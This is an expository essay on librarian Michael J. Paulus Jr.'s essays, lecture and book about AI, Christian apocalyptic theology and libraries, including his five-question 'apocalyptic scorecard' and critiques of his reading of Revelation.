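# Michael J. Paulus Jr.'s essays and talks on AI, faith, libraries and higher education

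## Who is Michael Paulus, and what has he written and said about AI?

Michael J. Paulus Jr. is an academic librarian who writes about artificial intelligence from the standpoint of Christian theology. Since July 2024 he has led the libraries of Creighton University, a Jesuit university with campuses in Omaha, Nebraska, and Phoenix, Arizona. His main book on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination* (2023). He has also produced a larger body of short work, made up of blog posts, a campus lecture, interviews, a church class and talks to librarians. The earliest dates from 2018, when few people outside the technology industry were interested in AI. Paulus told the librarian Lauren Hays (2026), in *Interview with Author Michael Paulus on Hope in the Library*, that when he started his first two books on AI it was hard to find people who wanted to think about its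 impact at all.

### From biblical studies to libraries

Paulus's first degree was in business administration, from the University of Washington. He then studied at Princeton Theological Seminary for a Master of Divinity, the usual graduate degree for people preparing for ministry, and specialized in biblical studies. While there, he worked on a project on the Dead Sea Scrolls, a collection of ancient Jewish manuscripts, and began reading the apocalyptic literature that his later work on AI depends on. He received a library degree from Rutgers in 2004. According to bepress' *About Michael J. Paulus, Jr*, an academic profile page from his Seattle years, his last degree is a Doctor of Ministry from Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, with an emphasis on science and technology. He worked on this degree, a professional doctorate rather than a research PhD, from 2017 to 2021, when he also began publishing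 on AI.

His library career started in 2004 with the special collections at Princeton Seminary. In 2006 he moved to Whitman College in Walla Walla, Washington, to run its archives, and in 2011 he became dean of the library at Seattle Pacific University, a Christian university founded by Free Methodists. From 2016 he also oversaw educational technology there as an assistant provost. His latest move, to Creighton University as university librarian, was probably in 2024. *Creighton names new University librarian* gives a starting date of July 1 without a year, but it credits him with 20 years of library work, which would date the move to 2024 if counted from the start of his career. A Seattle congregation also still listed him as Seattle Pacific's dean that April, in Westside Presbyterian Church's *Getting Our (Biblical) Story Straight on AI and Christian Discipleship* (2024).

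Before he turned to AI, Paulus wrote mostly about books and the institutions that keep them. The publication list in Creighton University's *Michael Paulus* runs from "The Use and Abuse of Books" (2005) through studies of a nineteenth-century seminary library, blogs as archival records, and the merging histories of libraries, archives and museums. He told Hays that he became a librarian when people kept announcing that the internet would replace libraries and digital resources would replace print. He thought too many of the profession's leaders talked about change and too few about continuity, and the same complaint underlies much of what he says about AI.

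None of Paulus's four degrees is in computing, and he relies on other people's accounts of how AI systems work. One podcast host introduces him as a theologian, which is reasonable shorthand, though he has spent his career running libraries. He brings to AI his training in reading ancient visionary texts and long practical experience of institutions adopting new technology.

### AI and Faith

Paulus reaches the public partly through AI and Faith, a nonprofit that began in Seattle and tries to bring the major religions into discussions of AI ethics. David Brenner, a lawyer who had specialized in technology risk, started it after he stopped practicing. He told the story on a podcast in 2023, in Beatrice Institute's *transcript for episode 84*. A librarian at his church, beside the University of Washington, had displayed a book about AI escaping human control in the church library. Brenner thought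 the idea silly until he saw the names of Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the back cover. He tried some programs on AI and faith at that church and at another on the edge of Amazon's campus. People liked them, and he began to gather professors, pastors and technologists into a network.

Brenner thought religion could add depth. The big questions about AI seemed to him to be the old questions of faith: who we are compared with the things we make, whether we have free will, what work is for, and where our standards of truth and justice come from.

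Brenner and his colleagues also had a grievance about the Partnership on AI, an industry body for AI ethics that five large technology companies had recently set up. They could find just one religiously oriented group among its many nonprofit partners, as they noted in AI and Faith's *Announcing the Formation of "Faith Perspectives on AI"*, which dates from about the end of 2017 and uses the network's first name. They also disputed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that traditional scriptures have nothing to say about genetic engineering or AI. They replied that hundreds if not thousands of technology professionals around Seattle are themselves religious, so faith communities already have members with the relevant expertise.

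Seven organizations joined at the start, including a Muslim association, a synagogue, two churches and Seattle Pacific's business school. Brenner, a Christian, made the network multi-faith for a pragmatic reason. He had helped bring religious groups into a global health alliance and concluded that secular institutions listen better when religions come together and argue for the points they agree on. AI and Faith became a Washington nonprofit corporation on October 17, 2018, after what it called a year of organizing. It had about 130 experts in 2023 and 165 the following spring. More recently it has moved into training. In October 2025 it and the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, launched a project meant to give pastors, imams and religious educators practical tools for dealing with AI's risks, according to the institute's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and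 Responsible AI Initiative* (2025).

Paulus joined AI and Faith in April 2018, six months before it incorporated, and is an advisor. AI and Faith says its advisors counsel the board and research fellows, provide content and take speaking roles. He is an early member of a large roster, but he was not on the first board, and the organization's positions are not necessarily his.

AI and Faith's website has little about Paulus. Its short profile, *Michael J. Paulus*, is slightly out of date and still lists his library book as forthcoming. The site also has one interview, *A Conversation in Faith with Michael Paulus*, from mid-2022, and *Book Review on AI, Faith, and the Future*, about a collection he co-edited. His 2023 book appears in a list of research. None of these is an article under his own name; those come from his blog and his universities.

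### The Seattle Pacific group and its book

In February 2018, Paulus and two colleagues, the business ethicist Bruce Baker and the theologian Mike Langford, started the blog *Digital Wisdom* on Patheos, a website that hosts writing on religion. Their first post, *The Beginning of Digital Wisdom*, argues that everyone is "digitally naïve", including experts. According to the post, people use tools whose workings they cannot see, have lost the old filters for judging what to trust, and seldom ask about values before adopting something new. It proposes Christian tradition as one resource for doing better. In 2019 the three published an academic version, "A Framework for Digital Wisdom in Higher Education", in *Christian Scholar's Review*.

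Around the same time, Paulus organized a larger faculty group at Seattle Pacific. Its seven members were Paulus, Baker, Langford, Rebekah Rice (philosophy), Phil Baker (psychology), Carlos Arias (computer science) and David Wicks (education), according to Seattle Pacific University's *A functional faith*, written when the group was new. Paulus wanted to know what AI would do to human beings and to work. Rice asked what kinds of thing engineers might end up making, and whether a machine could reach the point where switching it off would be wrong. Arias valued being close enough to Amazon, Microsoft and Google to talk to people there face to face. Paulus summed up the group's aim in a sentence he has repeated in various forms since: "Christian hope can offer a lot more than these tech hopes and fears."

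The group had planned from the outset to publish a set of essays, and Paulus and Langford edited the resulting book, *AI, Faith, and the Future* (2022). In the first half, which lays the foundations, Arias explains what AI is, Rice asks what "artificial" and "intelligence" mean, and Langford sets out a theological framework. The second half covers personhood, how digital systems reinforce behavior, learning skills, work, and sin and grace. The epilogue is a litany for use in worship. Paulus wrote the introduction, co-wrote the chapter on learning with Wicks, and contributed "Automation and Apocalypse: Imagining the Future of Work", whose title combines the subjects of the two halves of his later book.

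Some people belonged to both this group and AI and Faith. Bruce Baker was a contact for the network's founding announcement and sat on its first board, and the 2022 interview traces the book project back to Brenner's efforts to bring people together. Paulus, announcing the collection on his blog in *Lecture on AI and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, says it came out of the faculty group he organized. The two accounts can both be true. It matters for reading the collection that AI and Faith set out to start a conversation among people of several religions, while everyone in the Seattle Pacific group was, in Arias's words, "a committed Christian". The book includes many disciplines but only one faith, and no contributor has the role of questioning whether theology has something to offer.

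### Apocalypse, Revelation and new creation

The word "apocalyptic" in Paulus's title comes from the Greek for "uncovering," though most people now take "apocalypse" to mean the end of the world. In an early blog post on Patheos, *AI and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, Paulus points out that the *Oxford English Dictionary* lists the senses related to revelation first. The catastrophic sense of "apocalyptic" appears further down, among draft additions from 2008.

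In the older sense, an apocalypse is a type of writing produced by Jewish communities living under foreign empires. The Book of Daniel in the Hebrew Bible is one example. The writers described visions, often in coded images because openly criticizing an emperor was dangerous. The visions expressed their belief that the empire only looked permanent, that a greater power was at work behind events, and that ordinary people could take that power's side. Popular culture has mostly kept the literature's grim view of the present and not its hope for the future.

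The Book of Revelation, also called the Apocalypse of John, is the last book of the Christian Bible. It is written as a letter to seven churches in Roman Asia Minor, now western Turkey, and most commentators date it to the reign of the emperor Domitian (81–96 CE). It gives a message to each church, then describes a long series of visions that ends with two cities. Babylon, rich and violent and sure that it will last forever, stands for Rome, and it falls. New Jerusalem, the city of God, comes down from heaven to earth, where people already live, and the nations bring their treasures into it. This differs from many people's idea of Christianity, in which the good leave the earth and go to heaven.

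That arrival is the fullest picture of what Christians call new creation, the hope that God will renew the existing world. Early Christians believed that God had begun this renewal by raising Jesus from the dead. On that view, new creation is under way but unfinished, and people can take part in it now. Christians disagree about how much of the present world will carry over. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, a public lecture at Seattle Pacific, Paulus (2022) sides with the scholars who expect much of it to survive in transformed form. His whole project depends on this view, because if God were going to discard everything human beings have made and start again, there would be no point in asking whether AI might have a place in what comes next.

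### The 2023 book and the short works around it

In his 2023 book, Paulus argues roughly that people already talk about AI in terms that come from Christian stories about the end times, as a savior or a destroyer, often without knowing it. He thinks they would do better to go back to the original stories, which contain more than rescue and catastrophe. He calls the way of seeing found there the apocalyptic imagination, which exposes what is wrong in the present and looks for a better world that is already on its way. He argues that it can change how people think about AI and use it, and help them find good uses for what he calls artificial agency, the capacity of things people have made, from institutions to AI systems, to act with some independence. In Paulus's abstract, artificial agency "may help us create a better world", which a reader of any belief could accept or dispute. The book's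 trade description makes the stronger claim that it "may participate in new creation", which makes sense only to someone who thinks there is a new creation.

The book came out on May 15, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, but Paulus had sent the manuscript to the publisher before the chatbot appeared, as he explains in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Hope*. By the time readers had the book, he writes, almost everyone was having the conversations about AI that he had been hoping for.

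Titles are a poor guide to the order of his work, because he reuses them. "The Apocalyptic Imagination" turns up in the names of a blog post, a lecture and a book, and "Artificial Intelligence and Human Hope" is both a talk and an essay. The following pieces came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and therefore before the book as well:

- February 2018: the opening post of *Digital Wisdom*.
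- March 2018: Patheos' *Digital Divides* (2018), a post on unequal access, literacy and wisdom.
- About 2018: the post on the meaning of "apocalyptic", which is also a review of that year's AI documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*
- 2019: the article on digital wisdom in higher education.
- About December 2019: a blog post in which Paulus returns to "about nine theses" on technology that he had drafted for an anniversary of Martin Luther's ninety-five.
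- April 12, 2022: the Weter Lecture, his public lecture at Seattle Pacific, drawn from the book he was then finishing.
- Mid-2022: the interview with AI and Faith.

Nothing here falls in the gap between ChatGPT and the book. The remaining pieces all came after both:

- October 16, 2023: a book talk at a Seattle library, Paulus (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Hope*.
- 2023 or later: a podcast interview, Science and Spirituality Institute's *Will AI and Spirituality Co-Evolve?*
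- 2024: the essay "Artificial Intelligence and Human Hope", for Seattle Pacific's Center for Faithful Business.
- April 14, 2024: the class at Westside Presbyterian Church, with Brenner leading and Paulus as the guest.
- February 10, 2026: an online talk, listed in State Library of Kansas' *Hope in the Library* (2026), on his new book about libraries and AI.
- March 3, 2026: the interview with Hays about the same book.

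## How did his 2022 campus lecture use the Book of Revelation to judge AI?

The Weter Lecture is the fullest of Paulus's shorter works. In it he recounts a long history of information technology, reads Revelation as a story about two kinds of city, and ends with five questions to ask about any AI system. He calls the questions an "apocalyptic scorecard" and tries them out on a book of science fiction. Revelation plays a smaller part in his assessment of AI than the title suggests. He draws from it a standard of justice and a reason to hope that some technology is worth keeping, but the three questions he actually applies come from his history of information technology.

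### A very broad definition of AI

Paulus starts with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in 1921. In the play, people build artificial workers to free themselves from labor, stop creating anything, and face a robot revolt. He then turns to his own robot vacuum cleaner, which maps his floors and learns to avoid his dog's messes. It can't conclude that the dog makes too much work and should be removed, and if it tried, he would expect the dog to win. He worries more about the data it collects on his house, and still more about the AI that runs the factory where such machines are made, because that system covers a whole business and its workers.

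Paulus observes that "AI" can be defined so broadly that it includes a thermostat, or so narrowly that it includes nothing, since no machine matches the whole of human intelligence. He defines it as "automated data processing by computational artifacts." This definition avoids the question of whether machines think, and it kept the lecture applicable when ChatGPT appeared later that year. But it also groups payroll software with systems that make plans and act on them, and questions written to fit both may miss what is new about the planning systems. His introduction mentions warnings about superhuman AI only briefly.

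### Three old revolutions and a new one

Paulus counts three information revolutions before the present one. The first came with *Homo sapiens*, between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, when people began to leave behind art, complex weapons and schedules. They gained reflective attention, which let them stop reacting automatically, imagine alternatives and plan. He fears that AI is reversing this, as companies use it to compete for people's attention. He borrows an account of the damage from James Williams, who writes on the ethics of attention. A distracted person first fails to do what she meant to do. Over time she fails to become who she meant to be, and at worst she loses the ability to reflect and reason, which she needs to set goals.

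Cities began to appear after people took up farming some 12,000 years ago. Their courts, markets and temples let large numbers of people pursue goals that no individual could reach, an ability Paulus calls structural agency. This is the most original part of his history because it treats the city as an early case of artificial agency. Cities also brought hierarchy and disease. He thinks such structures, including AI, often become oppressive unless people keep correcting them, and that people now risk letting their own creations control them.

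Writing followed about 5,000 years ago, and libraries by the second millennium BCE. They made knowledge augmentation possible, since each generation could add to what earlier ones had written down. Apocalyptic literature belongs to this revolution too. Scribes wrote it, and in Revelation a voice orders John to write what he sees in a scroll. Paulus warns that technology can now automate deception and distraction as easily as learning.

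The fourth revolution, automation, therefore threatens something from each of the other three. This scheme may be too neat. For the threats, Paulus relies on other writers' books about distraction and technological control, and he offers no measurements of attention or learning. The earlier revolutions also had mixed effects in his own account. The mental leap that let people share information also let them share misinformation, and cities brought inequality along with their benefits. We can't conclude from that history whether automation will be a net loss.

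### The quarrel with Jacques Ellul

Paulus illustrates today's technological city with Las Vegas, where Amazon held a public event on AI and robotics in 2019. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had announced "a golden age of AI." When the pandemic arrived a year later, Amazon nearly doubled its human workforce to do what its automation could not. A 2021 *New York Times* investigation found that the company's employment systems had led to high turnover, stalled benefits and mistaken firings. Paulus calls Amazon's warehouses "machine cities" and asks where human beings fit in them.

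Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant theologian, had a bleak answer. In *The Technological Society*, he used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, whether or not it involves a machine. Fasching explains in *Ellul and Utopia* that Ellul thought nobody could opt out, because a business or society that chooses a less efficient method falls behind its competitors. Ellul compared a modern person to a token in a slot machine, which starts the machine but has no further part in its operation.

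In his companion book, *The Meaning of the City*, Ellul makes the case from the Bible. Cain, the first murderer, also builds the first city. In *Ellul's City in Scripture and Poetry*, Haskett (2018) summarizes Ellul's argument that God had offered Cain protection but Cain preferred to provide his own. Ellul thought every later city builder, including the kings of Israel, did the same. He concluded that nobody can reform the city and that God will have to replace it, and he wrote that "there is no continuity" between the old world and the new.

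Paulus had already responded to Ellul's book in a 2019 Patheos blog post, *The Meaning of the City*, where he calls it both stimulating and unsatisfying. He likes the way Ellul treats the city as something close to an ancient form of AI. But he objects that Cain's city and descendants also gave the world the arts and sciences, and that Ellul is too skeptical of what God can do with human work. He prefers the medieval theologian Hugh of St. Victor, who gave human tools a part in repairing a damaged creation.

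In the lecture, Paulus says that Ellul could not imagine a workable way to disrupt the technological system and saw little hope for the human city. This is somewhat unfair to Ellul. Haskett points to a chapter that begins with the claim that believers must live in these cities and goes on to Jeremiah's instruction to the exiles in Babylon to seek the city's welfare. Fasching quotes a passage in which Babel, once people stop treating it as sacred, becomes an ordinary city and then the city of God. Ellul also agreed that the story ends in a city, but he denied that anything people had built would be part of it.

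Ellul also had a practical reason for caution. According to Fasching, he believed that people who put their hope in what technology will give them end up obeying it, and that only a hope from outside the system frees them to resist. This seems to me the hardest problem for Paulus's optimism, and Paulus does not deal with it. His suggestion that AI may have a place in the new creation could be useful to companies selling AI to Christians.

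### Does Revelation 21:26 include technology?

Paulus reads Revelation's Babylon and New Jerusalem as both present in every actual city, rather than as a simple sequence in which Babylon falls and New Jerusalem takes its place. He follows the biblical scholar David deSilva, who points out that the plot jumps around. John mentions New Jerusalem coming down in chapter 3, long before he describes it in chapter 21, and an angel announces Babylon's fall well before John shows it. In this reading, people belong to one city or the other by what they do. Babylon is present wherever the powerful exploit workers, kill to keep order and expect to rule forever. People take part in New Jerusalem through love, service and patient endurance.

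The key verse for AI is Revelation 21:26, in which people bring "the glory and the honor of the nations" into New Jerusalem. Paulus reasons that ancient cities depended on trades such as metalworking, glassmaking and carpentry, so it is "easy to imagine some technology" among the gifts. He argues that some technologies will perish with Babylon, while others, possibly including AI, will have a permanent place in the new city.

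The verse may not refer to objects. The page *complete verse (Revelation 21:26)* on TIPs, a reference site for Bible translators, includes two conflicting sets of advice. A United Bible Societies handbook takes "glory" and "honor" to mean treasure and wealth. Notes from SIL International, another translation organization, list that as one of three possible meanings but recommend the ordinary one, splendor and respect.

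John's source, Isaiah 60, supports the handbook. In it, foreign nations bring gold and incense to Jerusalem, and Mathewson (2002), in *The Destiny of the Nations in Revelation 21:1-22:5*, traces verse by verse how John reworks it. But Mathewson also shows that John's word for "glory" connects the scene to his language of worship, and he agrees with the commentator G. K. Beale that bringing glory into the city is spatial language for something that isn't spatial. If so, the kings are giving their allegiance and need not be carrying anything. Even if they are carrying gifts, Isaiah's gold and incense are tribute from nations that once destroyed Jerusalem and now make it rich, and neither Isaiah nor John lists tools among the gifts.

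Paulus has sometimes gone further than Revelation does. In *Fear and Loathing in the Technological City*, an early 2020 post on Patheos, he writes that "the glories of Babylon are brought into New Jerusalem." John writes that the glory of the nations is brought in. In his account, Babylon's musicians and craftsmen vanish when the city falls, and he never says that they reappear elsewhere.

Still, Mathewson partly supports Paulus. He argues that the kings and nations who enter the city are the same ones who used to serve Babylon, now converted. So at least some of what belonged to Babylon can enter the city, although Mathewson is talking about people. He also insists that John puts sweeping judgment next to sweeping salvation without letting either cancel the other, because both remain possible for the nations. That fits Paulus's sorting of good technologies from bad ones better than it fits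 Ellul's blanket condemnation. But the plainest detail of the scene supports Ellul, since the city comes down from God and no human builds it.

I put more weight on Paulus's general belief that God renews the old world than on this verse. His wording has also become more careful. In the 2019 post, he stated outright that artificial forms of agency "are participating in new creation." In *Hope and Longing in Las Vegas* (Patheos, 2021), he wrote that "it could be argued" that good technologies will triumph along with the holy city. In the lecture, he said only that they "may" triumph.

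The theologian Jonathan Barlow uses the same verse in *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, a 2026 essay for the Theopolis Institute. He observes that in the Bible outsiders usually invent things first and God's people take them over later. The Israelites furnished their tabernacle with treasure they had carried out of Egypt, and Barlow thinks AI might be plunder of this kind. This biblical precedent for putting suspect materials to good use would have helped the lecture. Barlow also says "perhaps" when he imagines AI going through the gates.

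### The five questions

The scorecard is the practical result of all this. In plainer words than his, Paulus asks:

1. What are the system's ultimate goals, who had a say in them, and can people keep questioning and revising them?
2. Does it help people act together toward shared goals, and does anyone keep checking that it adds to their power to act?
3. Are the people who use it learning more and becoming wiser, and is the system helping?
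4. Does it make politics, the economy and society more just and more peaceful?
5. What habits and practices will keep people from being shaped by the system alone, and how can they reject it, fix it or resist it when it fails?

None of the five questions mentions God or new creation. The first three are about whether AI protects what people gained in the earlier revolutions. The fourth uses John's charges against Babylon as a test, though Paulus says many secular critics share this concern and cites Ruha Benjamin's work on racism in software. The fifth draws on the formative practices, such as worship and service, by which Christians try to keep their attention on the right things. Someone who agrees with Ellul about verse 26, or who finds no value in Revelation, could ask all five unchanged. The hope that AI might belong in New Jerusalem gives Christians a reason to ask them but doesn't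 affect the answers.

### Trying the scorecard on *AI 2041*

Paulus's test case is *AI 2041*, a 2021 book by the AI expert Kai-Fu Lee and the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan, who wrote its ten stories. Lee ends by predicting a "radiant future" of plenty in which AI frees people from routine work to find out what makes them human. He admits there will be dangers, but says that in the stories human qualities such as a sense of justice and faith in human agency "always saved the day." Paulus doesn't think the stories support this, for reasons he gives under the first three headings of the scorecard.

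He finds that characters reflect alone, if at all, and that AI mostly hinders reflective attention. In "The Golden Elephant", an insurance app using biased data steers a character away from a relationship it rates as too risky. In "Gods Behind the Masks", deepfakes trap another character in a world of deception.

Structural agency is also weak in the stories. People hand over more and more decisions to machines. They struggle to find dignity once their work is gone ("The Job Savior"), or do jobs that exist only until AI can take them over ("The Holy Driver"). Two stories, "Isle of Happiness" and "Dreaming of Plenitude," are about helping people to fulfill themselves, but Paulus sees no shared institutions in them where people could think about ethics together. Lee concedes that the move to an age of plenty would take an improbable change in corporations, unlikely cooperation between nations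 and an implausible end to greed and vanity. This concession is Paulus's best evidence that the stories give little reason to expect a happy ending, since Lee is the optimist.

On knowledge augmentation, Paulus remarks that "there are no libraries in *AI 2041*." Printed books matter only after the digital society collapses, and education seems to be mostly about skills for whatever jobs are left. He mentions a partial exception in "Twin Sparrows," where two estranged brothers combine their perspectives and their personal AIs, and both see more of the world as a result. The remark about libraries is a librarian's observation and anticipates his later work on them, but it is a weak argument because a story can leave out libraries without implying that its world has none. His better point is that the book never identifies what shared sources of knowledge people would use to build the future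 Lee wants.

Paulus does not separately address the justice question, which draws most on Revelation, or the fifth question here. He mentions war, the subject of "Quantum Genocide," and compares the whole picture to Babel, which is in Genesis. So he makes almost no use of Revelation's two cities in the one case he works through.

### Can it settle a disagreement?

If Lee filled in the scorecard himself, he could say that freedom from routine work gives people more time to reflect, and score his future well on the first question. Paulus would reply that free time is no use without communities that teach reflection. The scorecard doesn't specify what evidence would settle the disagreement. It has no measures, no passing mark, and no guidance on what to do about a system that spreads knowledge while taking decisions out of people's hands. Paulus asks whether a system's goals are "sufficiently"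 critical, diverse and participatory, but never says how much is sufficient.

The scorecard works better on flagrant cases. Almost anyone would agree that a system that fires people by mistake fails the second question. Paulus had already gathered the evidence to score Amazon, but unfortunately he didn't. The scorecard is already useful for guiding a discussion, and some of its questions could easily be made stricter. An employer could count wrongful dismissals and how long it took to reverse them, and a school could test whether students who use an AI tutor remember more.

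In the 2021 Patheos post, Paulus admits that it is not always clear which technologies deform people and which transform them for the better. He gives the machine gun and the atom bomb as examples of thresholds crossed, and warns that people will cross others before they realize they shouldn't have. If he is right, a further difficulty is that people who ask a list of questions beforehand will sometimes get the wrong answers.

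### What the 2023 book added

The book follows the lecture's order and keeps some of its headings. Its Las Vegas chapter has the longest history. It began as the 2020 blog post and became a conference paper, *Hope and Longing in Las Vegas*, in which Paulus (2021) discussed Ellul and John alongside the journalist Hunter S. Thompson. Paulus left Thompson out of the lecture. The table matches the lecture's sections with the chapters listed in the book's contents.

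| Section of the lecture | Chapter of the book | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Introduction: Imagined and Real AI | 14 |
| Information Revolutions and Revelations | 1. Information Revolutions and Revelations | 25 |
| The Image of the City: Or, Hope and Longing in Las Vegas | 2. Hope and Longing in Las Vegas | 19 |
| Recovering the Apocalyptic Imagination | 3. The Apocalypse | 17 |
| None | 4. Technological Apocalypses | 21 |
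| None | 5. Our Information Apocalypse | 13 |
| An Apocalyptic Scorecard | 6. Assessing Real and Imagined AI | 26 |
| None | Epilogue: Reimagining the Present | 7 |

The lecture moves fastest between its reading of Revelation and its assessment of AI, going from an ancient vision of a city to a checklist for software in a couple of pages. In the book, Chapters 4 and 5 come between these two parts and make up about a quarter of the length. The assessment grew the most, from less than two pages in the lecture to the longest chapter in the book. That chapter's title refers to both real and imagined AI.

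One review of the book, Graham (2023), *Michael J. Paulus Jr, Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, runs two pages in the journal *Theology*. The bookseller Logos also carries an endorsement as advertising. The endorser calls Paulus's account of AI "thoughtful, measured, and engaging" although he uses the theme of apocalypse throughout, and so seems to have expected the word "apocalypse" to put readers off.

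## What does he tell churches and the public to hope and fear from AI?

Paulus tells general audiences that AI can do a lot of good if people decide in advance what they want from it. He warns mostly about surveillance, bias, distraction and people handing too many decisions to machines. He says very little about AI systems that nobody can control.

### Why he distrusts fear

Paulus explains his objection to fear most clearly in a post about the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which Patheos published on November 20, 2018. The film opens with a line from *Frankenstein*, shows a Terminator crushing a human skull, and covers job losses, autonomous weapons and propaganda. Near the end, Elon Musk says that people must merge with AI or be left behind. Paulus quotes a reviewer, Lauren deLisa Coleman, who thought the filmmakers were aiming for "paralysis by fear." Coleman argued that general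 mayhem no longer moves anyone, and that a film meant to start a movement has to connect with a particular cultural story. Paulus agrees that the film leaves viewers in a "narrative vacuum."

Paulus would rather people began with anticipation. In the Patheos post, he borrows the theologian John Haught's idea that faith means being grasped by a future that is on its way. He also takes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's advice to stop chasing new technology and start leading it. Paulus wants both kinds of anticipation, although Floridi is talking about planning and Haught about something that arrives whether or not anyone planned for it.

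He came back to the film when his faculty group at Seattle Pacific watched it together. In *Trust in Technology*, a later post on Patheos, he complains that it leaves viewers mistrusting even themselves, along with the machines, the companies and the governments that should regulate them. He doesn't ask readers to trust AI instead, because human creations inherit human flaws. He borrows another idea from Floridi, who thinks companies can earn trust by showing what they do, taking responsibility for it and giving people the power to object. This post is more practical than the earlier one, because customers and voters could demand all three.

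Paulus offers no evidence that frightened people do nothing. The film ends with a complaint that AI has "almost no regulations," which fairly clearly suggests regulation as a next step. A frightening book about AI escaping human control also prompted David Brenner to begin the work that led to AI and Faith, the network Paulus joined. Paulus is more convincing when he says that people need more than a warning to know what to build instead.

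### Science fiction and the right to refuse

Paulus was reading novels this way for the magazine *The Curator* three years before that post. In January 2015 he reviewed Dave Eggers's novel about a technology company in *The Wisdom of The Circle*. *The Apocalypse of Seveneves* followed in August and discussed Neal Stephenson's novel, in which the moon breaks apart, the debris destroys life on the Earth's surface, and a few survivors in space start again. He thought both books were hard to classify as utopian or dystopian. He advised readers to approach Stephenson's as they would an ancient apocalypse, hoping to find a new beginning in the end it describes.

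Five thousand years later in the novel, the survivors' descendants are still arguing about "Amistics," a word Stephenson coined from "Amish" for a culture's choices about which technologies to use. One culture, the Blues, studies the records of the blogger Tavistock Prowse, who divided his time between games, texting and social media and ended up fueling a rebellion. They call this "Tav's Mistake" and refuse to repeat it. Their engineers put their best electronics into robots, and they still have nothing to match an old smartphone. Paulus admires how Stephenson makes restraint part of progress.

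This collective refusal is missing from the advice Paulus gave in his 2022 interview with AI and Faith. He describes three responses to a technology:

- **Rejection:** a person stays off a social media platform because of the harm it does.
- **Reluctant acceptance:** a person dislikes the platform but uses it to keep in touch with others.
- **Proactive design:** people admit AI's downsides, look for ways it could help human beings flourish, and work toward those.

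He prefers proactive design, and the documentary post suggests this is because a person who only refuses or tolerates a technology is still reacting to what somebody else has made. But his examples of rejection and reluctant acceptance involve one person and one platform, while he places proactive design at a "more macro level," which makes refusal look like a private choice. A legislature can also refuse, by deciding that nobody should build a certain kind of system, and this is close to what the Blues do. He also doesn't explain how most people in a congregation, who will never design an AI system, would take part in proactive design.

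### Moral imagination in a plural society

Paulus thinks good design depends on moral imagination, the ability to think broadly about what matters and what human beings are for. In *Trust in Technology*, he cites the philosopher Mark Johnson, who thinks this ability starts with the needs of survival, grows to include care and trust, and finally becomes a search for meaning. Johnson sees no need for religion in this process, but Paulus replies that religious stories about how the world began and where it is going help people learn whom to trust, and how. He also told AI and Faith that technology is older than the religions, so believers have long dealt with new tools.

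Paulus hopes that a society of many beliefs can agree on where it wants to go and then ask how technology could help. But his own favorite picture of the destination is the New Jerusalem, a distinctly Christian city that has no temple because God's presence fills it and Christ lights it. A Muslim or an atheist might want the city's justice without the rest. Paulus partly allows for this by saying that the apocalyptic imagination can affirm an "ethical minimum" for judging technologies, which other people could accept for their own reasons. He has less to offer on disagreements beyond that minimum, such as whether a chatbot should ever lead prayers.

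### From medieval crafts to AI

Paulus makes his most compact religious case for AI in "Artificial Intelligence and Human Hope," a four-paragraph essay he wrote in 2024 for Seattle Pacific's Center for Faithful Business. The essay relies on the twelfth-century theologian Hugh of St. Victor. Hugh distinguished the work of God, who creates out of nothing, from the work of nature and the work of people, who make new things out of existing ones. Human work is flawed and often damages what God made. But Hugh believed that God's work in Christ transforms everything, including what people make, so human tools and skills have a part in repairing the world.

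Paulus then extends this to AI, which he admits is far more complex than anything Hugh knew. He says it too can add to human knowledge and ability, and can help people make new things and mend damaged ones. When AI is "connected with the work of a greater agent," Christians may hope that it will participate in new creation.

If AI is a tool like a plow, the step from Hugh is sound, though the same argument would apply to a spreadsheet. Paulus's own idea of artificial agency complicates it. Hugh's scheme has three makers, none of them a tool, and a system that acts with some independence begins to look like a fourth. Paulus had noticed this in *Forms of Creation*, a Patheos post from December 2018, where he calls AI systems "artificial artificers" whose creative powers people must relate properly to other forms of creation. He also warns there about "unrestrained creation" and observes that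 the human urge to create resists restraint. His 2024 essay for business readers is more cheerful because it leaves all of this out, perhaps only because it is so short.

Hugh also valued learning for what it does to the learner. *Constructing the Ark of Wisdom in the Age of AI* (2024), a conference paper that also applies Hugh to AI, concludes that AI can assist a person's moral and spiritual life only up to a point, because nobody else can do the memorizing or take the reading to heart for them. Someone who reads an AI summary instead of a book may save a week but become no wiser. Paulus would probably agree, since he worries about attention elsewhere, but in the essay he puts no such limit on what AI can add to human knowledge. He also does not explain how anyone could tell whether a system is connected with God's work, although his conclusion depends on it.

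The argument wasn't new in 2024, since the blog post is more than five years older. Hugh doesn't appear in the Weter Lecture or in the chapter titles of Paulus's 2023 book, though a chapter may discuss him. It would be a little surprising if none did, because Paulus opens the essay by mentioning the book's "historical and theological resources." He had also found modern support in the English writer Charles Williams. In *From the City to the Cloud* (2019), a talk at a literary festival, he set Williams against Ellul because Williams thought that people doing technological work could share in God's creating.

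### Different words for different audiences

In October 2023 Paulus prepared slides for a talk about the book at Folio, a library in Seattle. The following April, Brenner planned to interview him in a church class called "Where Are We Going? Death, Apocalypse and AI." Westside Presbyterian Church advertised a comparison of the Bible's story with the stories told by big technology companies, by "accelerationists," who want faster AI development, and by transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits with technology. It invited members to engage with AI "secure in God's ultimate plans." The Science and Spirituality Institute introduced his podcast interview by calling him "fundamentally optimistic" and his proposal a hopeful middle course between dystopia and utopia. These descriptions come from his hosts, and they suggest that people invite him partly for reassurance.

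Paulus's wording shifts between two descriptions of his 2023 book, which are almost identical until the last sentence. In the version on the bookseller Logos's site, that sentence says AI could have a part in new creation and refers to the "Christian apocalyptic imagination." On his own page for the book, Paulus replaces new creation with a better world and drops the word "Christian." The religious wording matches the abstract of the 2022 lecture, so the plainer version is probably a revision.

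Paulus claims more when he says AI has some part in new creation than when he says it helps people create a better world. He also changes who is acting, from people to God. Others can check whether life has improved, but nobody can check whether AI has some part in God's renewal of the world.

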